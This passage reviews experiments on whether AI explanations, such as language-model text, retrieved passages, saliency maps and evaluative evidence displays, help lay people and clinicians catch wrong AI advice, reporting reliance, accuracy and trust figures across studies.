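Links don't help people who don't open them, so a system could show the relevant passages on the screen. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this with giving people the full document or a language model's explanation. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong.

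| Available for checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Right overall | Accepted right facts | Caught wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 91% | about 74% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 84% | about 81% |
| Language model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 98% | about 41% |

The last two columns follow from the reported averages for accuracy and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30% of the facts were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the explanations made people much worse at detecting errors. People who read them accepted nearly every right fact but missed more than half of the wrong ones. People given passages worked faster than those given the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more right facts, probably because three paragraphs did not always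 contain the evidence.

The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each fact and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the fact. Participants could not open the article to check. The comparison fairly tests what happens when people have an argument and no way to check it. Its results apply less to explanations that quote their evidence, or to professionals who know the documents.

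In a related study with experts, *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed tool, an interface that splits a language model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims. It shows which of the answer's claims the papers support and which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers used both this interface and an ordinary one with citations to edit text the model had written.

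The researchers trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. The experiment measured reliance by how much of the text they changed, so it can't separate justified reliance from over-reliance. But it shows that doubt alone may not lead people to check. Martin-Boyle and colleagues point to the time limit and the crowded screen as reasons. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect this behaviour when checking still takes a lot of work.

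### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Medicine already does this with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, some had to wait 30 seconds, and others saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

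Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance in choosing which ingredient to remove to 48%, from 64% when people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. When the AI was wrong, people using the three designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, instead of 8%. But people with no AI picked it 49% of the time, so much of the harm from wrong advice remained. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

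Justified reliance also seems to have fallen. Overall, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the new designs and 56% with immediate advice. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right, by about five percentage points if we take the averages at face value. Vasconcelos and colleagues think relying on the AI takes more effort with such designs. That discourages people from accepting both good and bad advice without helping them tell the two apart.

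The more participants trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by asking doctors which version they preferred could therefore easily pick the one that misled them most. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, the improvement on wrong advice was clear only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

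### Evidence without a recommendation

All these designs eventually show the user the AI's recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes leaving it out, so that the user has no answer to accept by default. Instead, the user names the possibilities they are considering, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could see the evidence for and against it, then do the same for collapsed lung tissue.

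One way to produce such evidence is to calculate its weight, which compares how likely a finding $e$ is if a hypothesis $h$ is true with how likely it is otherwise:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive number supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used this method to show people evidence for and against their hypotheses, and compared it with an ordinary recommendation and with an explanation that omitted the recommendation. People who saw both kinds of evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than either of the other groups. They were slightly more likely to reject good advice than people who received a recommendation, but the gain in accuracy outweighed this in those tasks.

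Showing both sides may also help when the system still gives an answer, but the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues was too small to settle this. The loan study by He and colleagues included a chat assistant based on Miller's idea.

Withholding a recommendation makes less sense when the AI is much more accurate than the user and the evidence is hard to assess, because the user may overrule good advice for poor reasons. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best in some applications, such as those involving very large numbers of decisions. His proposal is better suited to problems where experts can judge the evidence themselves. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies it to photographs of skin lesions, showing which named concepts count for and against each diagnosis. A dermatologist can use the photograph to check whether a feature is present, but not whether the model has given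 it the right weight.

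## Does text improve understanding, or only the feeling of it?

A written explanation can easily leave a dermatologist feeling that she understands how much weight a model gives each feature of a mole, whether or not she does. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven displays of the kind data scientists use, such as SHAP charts and heat maps, once on their own and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose most among people who had rarely used explanation tools.

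Truss and colleagues did not ask any questions with right answers about the models, so the ratings could have risen even if nobody learned anything. They had also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to present each display as a decision aid and to include any accuracy gains from the original research. One explanation therefore mentioned that heat maps had raised factory inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how the model works. The researchers calculated that nearly all of the increase in trust came through the increase in perceived understanding. But the same people gave both ratings at the same time, and someone who liked the text might have raised both.

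### Five versions of a loan adviser

The loan experiment by He and colleagues is more informative because it measured both people's sense of understanding and their actual understanding. The 306 participants were online workers, and more than three quarters had no background in machine learning. For each of ten applications, they read eleven facts about the applicant, such as income and credit history, and decided alone whether the person was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their decision. At both stages they named the three facts that had influenced them most. Each correct decision earned a bonus of five pence.

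One group saw only the AI's answer. A second had a dashboard with a tab for each of five explanation methods. A third used the same five methods through a scripted chat, choosing prewritten questions from buttons and menus. A fourth used an evaluative chat, based on Miller's idea, that worked like the scripted one but also compared the facts the participant had named with the ones that influenced the model's answer. The last group could type anything to a GPT-4 chat assistant that generated its own replies.

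He and colleagues measured perceived understanding by having participants rate statements such as "I can understand why the system provided specific explanations." They tested actual understanding by scoring the three named facts against SHAP's ranking. In the table, RAIR measures how often participants followed right advice, and RSR measures how often they resisted wrong advice.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right overall | RAIR | RSR | Average minutes spent |
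|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Evaluative chat | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, so chat alone can't explain the effect. Only the scripted chat made people significantly more likely to accept right advice than no explanation did. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and no group matched the AI's 70% accuracy. People with the GPT-4 chat spent nearly three times as long as people with no explanation but were about as accurate.

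Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the evaluative chat and the scripted chat. This is a weak test of Miller's proposal, though, because participants using the evaluative chat still received a recommendation.

The GPT-4 group also did worst on the test of understanding, significantly worse than each of the other three groups with explanations. They called up the SHAP ranking, which showed the answer, more often than people with the scripted or evaluative chat did. But they looked at charts of how a single fact affects predictions only about 4 times each, compared with about 14 for the other chat users. Those repeated looks may have taught the other chat users which facts mattered. Some people in the GPT-4 group also asked the assistant whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, which would not have taught them much about the loan model.

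He and colleagues suspect that fluent conversation strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. The experiment did not test this directly, since participants did not rate their understanding before and after explaining the model. The GPT-4 group reported slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations, but the difference was not significant. He and colleagues added this group later, outside their preregistered plan, so differences between the people recruited at each stage could also have affected the comparison.

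### Feeling informed and being right

Across the loan experiment, people who felt they understood the important facts better were no more accurate. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.05 with this feeling and 0.33 with tested understanding. People with a stronger feeling of understanding agreed with the AI more often and were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong.

Tested understanding had a higher correlation with accuracy than the feeling of understanding did, but this may partly reflect agreement with the AI rather than an ability to judge it. People who scored well on the test were less likely to resist wrong advice, and so were people who felt they understood, by about the same amount (correlations of −0.30 and −0.29). Someone who weighs an application as the model does will score well on the test, but will also tend to agree with the model when it is wrong. Because the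 AI was right more often than the participants, agreeing with it more would also have made them more accurate.

The paper's abstract reports that chat can produce better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. But the hypothesis tests found no significant difference between the dashboard and either the scripted or the evaluative chat in perceived understanding, tested understanding or trust. The abstract's claim rests on slight differences that could easily be due to chance. The significant result for trust was that people with the dashboard, scripted chat or evaluative chat found the system more understandable and predictable than people with no explanation did. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) already cites the loan experiment as part of the evidence that chat improves objective understanding compared with static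 displays.

### Why TalkToModel did so much better

In the study by Slack and colleagues, healthcare workers answered far more questions correctly with TalkToModel than with a dashboard. This result and the loan experiment's can both be right because the participants had different tasks. With TalkToModel, they looked up facts about a model, which the system could supply. In the loan experiment, they had to decide whether an applicant was creditworthy. No explanation of the model contained that answer, and the model's prediction was wrong 30% of the time. A person could quickly find the model's most important feature and still accept a wrong prediction.

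TalkToModel also filled in templates, while GPT-4 wrote its own prose. The scripted chat in the loan experiment was closer to TalkToModel's approach, and its users did better on the test of understanding than the GPT-4 group. Freely written prose may explain the GPT-4 group's lower scores, but the GPT-4 chat also let people type their own questions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

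Researchers still commonly test whether participants can retrieve information from explanations. *SimXAI* (2026), for example, compares two chat systems on the same diabetes data that Slack and colleagues used, with questions that participants can answer from the system's explanations. Such a test shows whether a system is easy to use, which matters to busy nurses. To find out what participants have learned, researchers have to test them without the system.

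Kruschel and colleagues ran a pilot with 42 people who made decisions as part of their jobs. The model was an explainable boosting machine that predicted bicycle rentals. The researchers had trained it on too little data, so its curves included implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. Everyone saw the curves. Half could also question a chatbot, and the other half could read a fixed set of questions and answers. After 16 practice predictions with feedback, participants made more predictions without help and then answered multiple-choice questions about the model.

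| After the help was removed | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% |

Neither difference was significant, and the two groups' own predictions were about equally accurate. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change these results much. But with about 21 people per group, the figures are compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit of about 15 percentage points on the first set of questions. Many participants also made little use of the help. Both groups predicted rentals better than the flawed model did, but they may have relied on common sense about cycling and feedback during practice.

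### When less trusting people did better

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared explanations by people and machines. They asked 136 online participants to judge eight answers, four right and four wrong, to questions about short passages. Participants believed everything they saw came from an AI. Some saw highlighted words, chosen either by people or by software. Others saw explanations written by people or by ChatGPT, or a relevant extract from the passage. Every explanation supported its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

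No kind of explanation significantly changed performance. Participants judged 67.5% of answers correctly with ChatGPT's explanations, 76.7% with explanations written by people and 72.5% with none. With only about 15 participants in each group, the study could have missed a real difference. Across all groups, participants accepted 95% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones, although they could check every answer against a passage of no more than 175 words.

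People who trusted the AI more performed worse (correlation −0.38), as did those who were more satisfied with the explanations or found them more helpful. The group that saw the highlights participants rated least helpful had the highest score, 80.8%, barely above the 79.2% scored by people who judged the same questions without highlights. Pafla and colleagues suggest that unhelpful highlights made people read more carefully.

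The correlation is weaker evidence that trust causes mistakes than it appears. Participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers, so someone who had caught the four wrong ones had good reason to trust the AI less. Half is also an unusually high share of wrong answers. Nearly everyone accepted the right answers, so scores depended almost entirely on catching the wrong ones, and suspicion could only help. A doctor who was equally suspicious of a system that was right 95% of the time might do worse.

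### Language models as stand-in readers

In May 2026, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested narrative explanations, which turn SHAP scores into a few points of plain prose. Earlier automated ratings had given such text high marks for being plausible, coherent and easy to follow. The new study asked whether it helped readers judge forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. **No people took part. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations.**

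| Task for the language models | Right without the text | Right with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of a forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes if an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error for a new week after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an ordinary forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
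| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the drop in the last row was statistically significant. The text seems to have made the language models more likely to call any forecast reliable, which did little harm with ordinary data but halved their detection of corrupted data. The explanations described the corrupted inputs as if they made sense. In the second experiment, even text about a different week raised the language models' average confidence from 3.81 to 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for the correct text.

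Lukassen and colleagues think the harm might be greater with people, who may be more easily impressed by fluent writing. But using language models as readers could also have hidden a benefit. The models received the SHAP scores in every comparison in the table and could presumably read them, so a prose version added little new information. Such text is meant for doctors and managers, who often can't read the scores. The study is a reason to test narrative explanations on people, particularly with unusual data, but it can't show whether people understand more after reading them.

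### Explaining what a chart can't show

The best recent evidence that text can improve tested understanding comes from *Explanation Navigator* by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026). They first interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about charts of a credit model. One chart had curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about them changed. All nine tried to tell from these curves which facts had mattered most to the current score, and one reasoned that the steepest curve must belong to the most important fact. This is a mistake, because an applicant's payment record could have a steep curve but add little to the score if the record is close to average.

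Giving the interviewees more explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes. One person took a second chart as confirmation of their misreading because the two seemed to agree. An ordinary chat assistant supplied the right chart for each question but did not explain why the first chart was unsuitable, and people often kept their original interpretation.

Xuan and colleagues then built an assistant that tells users when a chart doesn't contain the answer to their question, explains why, and offers one that does. They tested it online with 316 mostly non-technical people, who practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without the assistant. For six of the ten questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

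| Help during practice | All questions, importance scores | All questions, curves | "Cannot tell" questions, importance scores | "Cannot tell" questions, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 49.3% | 40.1% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Assistant that explains the chart's limits | 61.5% | 49.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Assistant that also offers a suitable chart | 76.0% | 72.0% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Scores also rose on the four questions the chart could answer. They would have fallen if an assistant that keeps pointing out what a chart can't show had simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. People with either assistant practised for longer than those with only a note, which may account for some of their advantage. Practice time can't easily explain why people with the full assistant did better than those whose assistant only explained limits, since both groups took about 16 minutes.

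Participants answered far more questions correctly with the full assistant but did not find the charts significantly easier to understand, so a survey of perceived ease would have missed most of the benefit. The experiment tested whether people could read an explanation correctly, but participants did not have to accept or reject any of the model's predictions. It also had no group using an ordinary chat assistant, so the only evidence that ordinary chat fails to correct misreadings comes from the nine interviews.

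### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for signs of testing on people. They read the 253 papers that the search returned and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

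The true share is probably much higher. The search terms included "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of research. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so any that described their participants in other words would have been counted as untested. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about one in five included an evaluation with users.

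Some of the 128 papers that involved people offer little evidence of understanding. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants whether they found the system explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with obvious mistakes.

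## Do written explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice?

Most people in the experiments so far were online workers or students, and few had any training in the subject of the advice. Kayser and colleagues tested 85 people who had learned to read chest X-rays, from medical students to doctors training in radiology, mostly in the UK and Romania. None was a specialist radiologist. Kayser and colleagues wanted people who knew enough to disagree with an AI system but would still pay attention to its advice.

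### One finding, four displays

Each participant read 80 X-rays, each shown with some details about the patient and a single finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. They then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Participants saw no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a saliency map for 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for 20. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same network suggested every finding and was right 70% of the time in each set of 20. The most accurate fifth of participants earned double pay.

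Three experienced radiologists had already judged whether each finding was right. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it gave about the X-ray. This rating, called explanation correctness, is separate from faithfulness. When the finding was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed to signs that would be relevant to it. A wrong finding can therefore have a highly rated explanation, such as one that describes a real opacity with another cause.

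Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a better-rated half and a worse-rated half, which gave four combinations with right and wrong advice.

| Combination | AI's suggestion in the published example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing: wrong advice, poor explanation | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | The explanation helped clinicians notice the mistake |
| Misleading: wrong advice, good explanation | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) | The explanation led clinicians to agree with the mistake |
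| Confusing: right advice, poor explanation | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | Clinicians did worse than with the advice alone |
| Convincing: right advice, good explanation | Pneumonia | Clinicians were very accurate, especially with text |

In the atelectasis case, the poor explanation helped because it made clinicians doubt a wrong diagnosis, but in the aspiration case the same kind of doubt made them reject a correct one. The haemorrhage case is the most worrying for developers. If they made the explanations more accurate without improving the diagnoses, some wrong diagnoses that clinicians would have doubted would become convincing, and clinicians would catch fewer mistakes.

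### More agreement, whether or not the advice was right

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Differences appeared only when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by whether the advice was right and how good the explanation was.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text compared with text and map | −7.3 |
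| Wrong advice | Text compared with map | −6.2 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text compared with text and map | +5.7 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text compared with map | +6.6 |
| Revealing and convincing cases | Text and map compared with no explanation | +6.3 |
| Revealing and convincing cases | Text and map compared with text | +7.1 |
| Revealing and convincing cases | Text and map compared with map | +4.5 |

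Text alone made people somewhat more likely to agree with the AI. They agreed with 67.3% of X-ray findings explained only by a sentence, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. The extra agreement lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong and raised it when the advice was right but badly explained. In misleading cases, people given text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people given no explanation.

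Kayser and colleagues' conclusion that text leads to "severe overreliance" is stronger than these results support. For wrong advice as a whole, they report significant differences only between text and the two displays that included a map. They report a significant difference between text and no explanation only for misleading cases. Only about 24 of the 80 X-rays had wrong advice, and probably fewer than 12 were misleading cases, because wrong advice usually came with worse explanations. Some of the effects were also no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

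The benefit of combining text with a map remained after that correction. In revealing and convincing cases, estimated accuracy was 76.5% with text alone in the statistical model, which implies about 84% with both. (Another passage in the paper gives the gain over no explanation as 4.3 points instead of 6.3.) But a clinician can't tell whether a case is revealing or convincing unless she already knows whether the advice is right. In misleading and confusing cases, people who saw both did 3.9 points worse than people who saw no explanation, though this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). A hospital would get the benefit only if good explanations usually came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice.

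The participants' ratings suggest why a map might help. After each X-ray, they rated how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right. When they correctly rejected a finding, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. Apparently they took a bright patch in a place that made no sense as a sign that something was wrong. Poor sentences did not have this effect, perhaps because a network trained on radiologists' reports produces text that sounds like a radiologist's even when it is wrong. A map also makes the sentence easier to check, which Fok and Weld would expect to help. Adding the map to the text barely increased the average time spent on each X-ray, from 42.8 to 43.1 seconds. With no explanation, the average was 36.0 seconds.

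The text came from a small network that predates current systems. Its findings scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A current language model can write longer and more specific explanations. If these are also more accurate, more cases should be convincing, but more would also be misleading unless the diagnoses improved too.

### What clinicians preferred

After the X-rays, participants ranked the four supposed AI systems. Text had the best average rank, 1.85, followed by the combination at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and the saliency map at 3.11. Slightly more people put the combination first (40.0%) than text (38.9%), but more also put it last. Text scored highest on all five qualities in the survey, including trust and transparency. On average, participants thought the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were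 equally accurate.

The clinicians preferred text alone to maps alone, but they accepted more wrong advice with text. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, too, the design people liked better was not the safer one. The clinicians had some sense of what helped them, since they tended to rate explanations as more useful in cases they got right. This link was about equally strong for every kind of explanation, so the high ratings for text may reflect a general liking for it more than a particular inability to judge how useful it was.

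A later experiment with a medical chat system also found greater trust without a significant gain in accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners in China to each diagnose 40 patients with problems such as early lung cancer and tuberculosis. The system explained its diagnosis with highlighted text, a table, a flowchart or a decision tree. The doctors trusted and liked highlighted text most, although Chu and colleagues had predicted that they would trust it least. The format made no significant difference to accuracy.

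That null result is weak evidence about whether the text helped, because the doctors had almost no room to improve. They chose from three possible diagnoses and were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version of the system and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Every format also included an explanation, so no doctor saw the diagnosis alone.

### Adding words to marked images

Two studies of skin cancer give some support to combining text with marks on an image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), researchers trained an AI to find visible characteristics of melanoma, using 3,611 images annotated by 14 dermatologists. The AI diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two characteristics, and its explanation named them in words and outlined each one on the image. 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without the AI, then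 with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The explanations increased their confidence and trust compared with the diagnosis alone. But everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the increase in confidence.

The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone (p = 0.013). The size of the gain was unrelated to their self-reported experience. Neither study separates the effect of the words from that of the outlines. The gain could also have come from dermatologists accepting more right advice rather than rejecting more wrong advice.

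### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether marks on an image expose mistakes when the AI relies on something plainly irrelevant, which is when they should help most. The researchers deliberately built biased models for the test. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps laid over the chest X-ray, with no words.

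In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not correct this. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia.

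To catch this fault from the heat map alone, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was using bone density to detect age, and discount the prediction. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would have made the fault much easier to see. But a system that imitates radiologists' reports, like the one Kayser and colleagues tested, probably wouldn't have written it. Jabbour and colleagues did not include written explanations, so we can't tell from their experiment whether accurate ones would have helped.

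Another experiment, in 2022, compared two kinds of image explanation. Each of 220 US physicians, 132 of them in radiology, read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice that was wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the suspicious areas. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison, with a line of text saying that the patient's X-ray was similar to it. When the advice was right, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

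The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice more quickly, even when it was wrong. The researchers called this "simple trust", meaning relying on advice without verifying it. Written explanations are therefore not the only kind that can lead people to go along with advice. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows which kind of image worked better but not whether either was better than none.

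### Brain scans and rejected good advice

Some clinicians do more harm by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 participants look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Everyone read every scan three times, in separate sessions without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. These explanations were images too. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and more accurate, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

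*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, with 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians. The AI was right on 80% of scans. When it was right, its advice and annotations together multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With that help, someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. This improvement combines the effects of the advice and the annotations, so it doesn't measure how much the annotations helped.

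If an AI is right on 40 of 50 scans (80%), a reader can reject good advice 40 times but accept bad advice only 10 times. Rejecting good advice could therefore cause more wrong diagnoses in total, even if readers accept bad advice at a higher rate. The balance would be different if the AI were often wrong, or if a false diagnosis could lead to a risky operation.

Marking an image to explain an AI's prediction doesn't always help clinicians much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the increase from adding the map was not significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

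### Radiologists with GPT-4

Trials with large language models are closer to how doctors now get written advice. An early one, *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), found that explanations made three experienced doctors more likely to agree with diagnoses based on patients' complaints. Between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained possible errors, depending on the stage of the study.

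Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) counted right and wrong diagnoses separately in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw a different kind of text from GPT-4. The first kind contained a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief reason for each. The third contained step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

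| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The table gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. For the list of five, the table counts only the first diagnosis as GPT-4's answer, but the right diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases.

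Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain and the only significant one. Radiologists followed right diagnoses more often with it than with little or no explanation, particularly when the explanation contained mistakes, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses.

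GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists in that group got better advice. Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning still did better than those given the other two formats. But when they kept only the cases in which all three versions of the advice were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The second analysis leaves out the cases in which the advice differed most, which makes a real benefit harder to detect. The groups were also small, with 23 to 30 radiologists in each, so a few unusually skilled people could have affected the comparison.

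The poor result for the list of five is surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses, and Fok and Weld's maze example suggests that showing the alternatives should help people compare them. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything that isn't on it. That could explain why they stuck to the list, but not why they so often chose the first item when it was wrong. A brief reason for each diagnosis may not have given them enough information to choose between the five. To test this, researchers could give each of the five diagnoses reasoning as detailed as GPT-4 gave for a single diagnosis.

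The radiologists found all three kinds of text about equally helpful, but those given the list followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as the others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. As with the brain scans, the AI had already given the radiologists many of the correct diagnoses they missed.

### Doctors with few right answers to lose

The largest recent comparison of text with images seems more encouraging about doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Each doctor saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong on two or three of them. Some doctors saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written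 by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

With the AI's help, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct for about 33% of photographs, up from 11.5%. Text explanations raised this share by 17.7 points, the least of the four displays, while the prediction alone raised it by about 26. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the study for MIT, Zewe therefore writes that clinicians did best with no explanation. But the difference between text and the prediction alone was not significant (p = 0.268), so the experiment doesn't establish that text made the doctors less accurate.

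Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the doctors resisted the AI's mistakes, but a simpler explanation is that the doctors had very few right answers to lose. Without AI, they named the right disease about one time in nine. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but her accuracy would have stayed the same. Spitzer and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how often the radiologists' answer matched the AI's wrong one.

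The study also included 623 lay people, who had the easier task of telling melanoma from a harmless mole. They were right about 70% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had more room to fall. Wrong advice lowered it by 21.1 points with a text explanation and by 14.6 points without any explanation. The text rarely invented features. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." This is close to what Kayser and colleagues call a misleading case, because the explanation uses a visible feature to support a wrong conclusion.

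Text clearly helped the doctors in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. A doctor whose confidence matches her accuracy knows better when to ask a dermatologist, even if her first diagnosis is no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, the correlation was weaker with the other displays but persisted with text.

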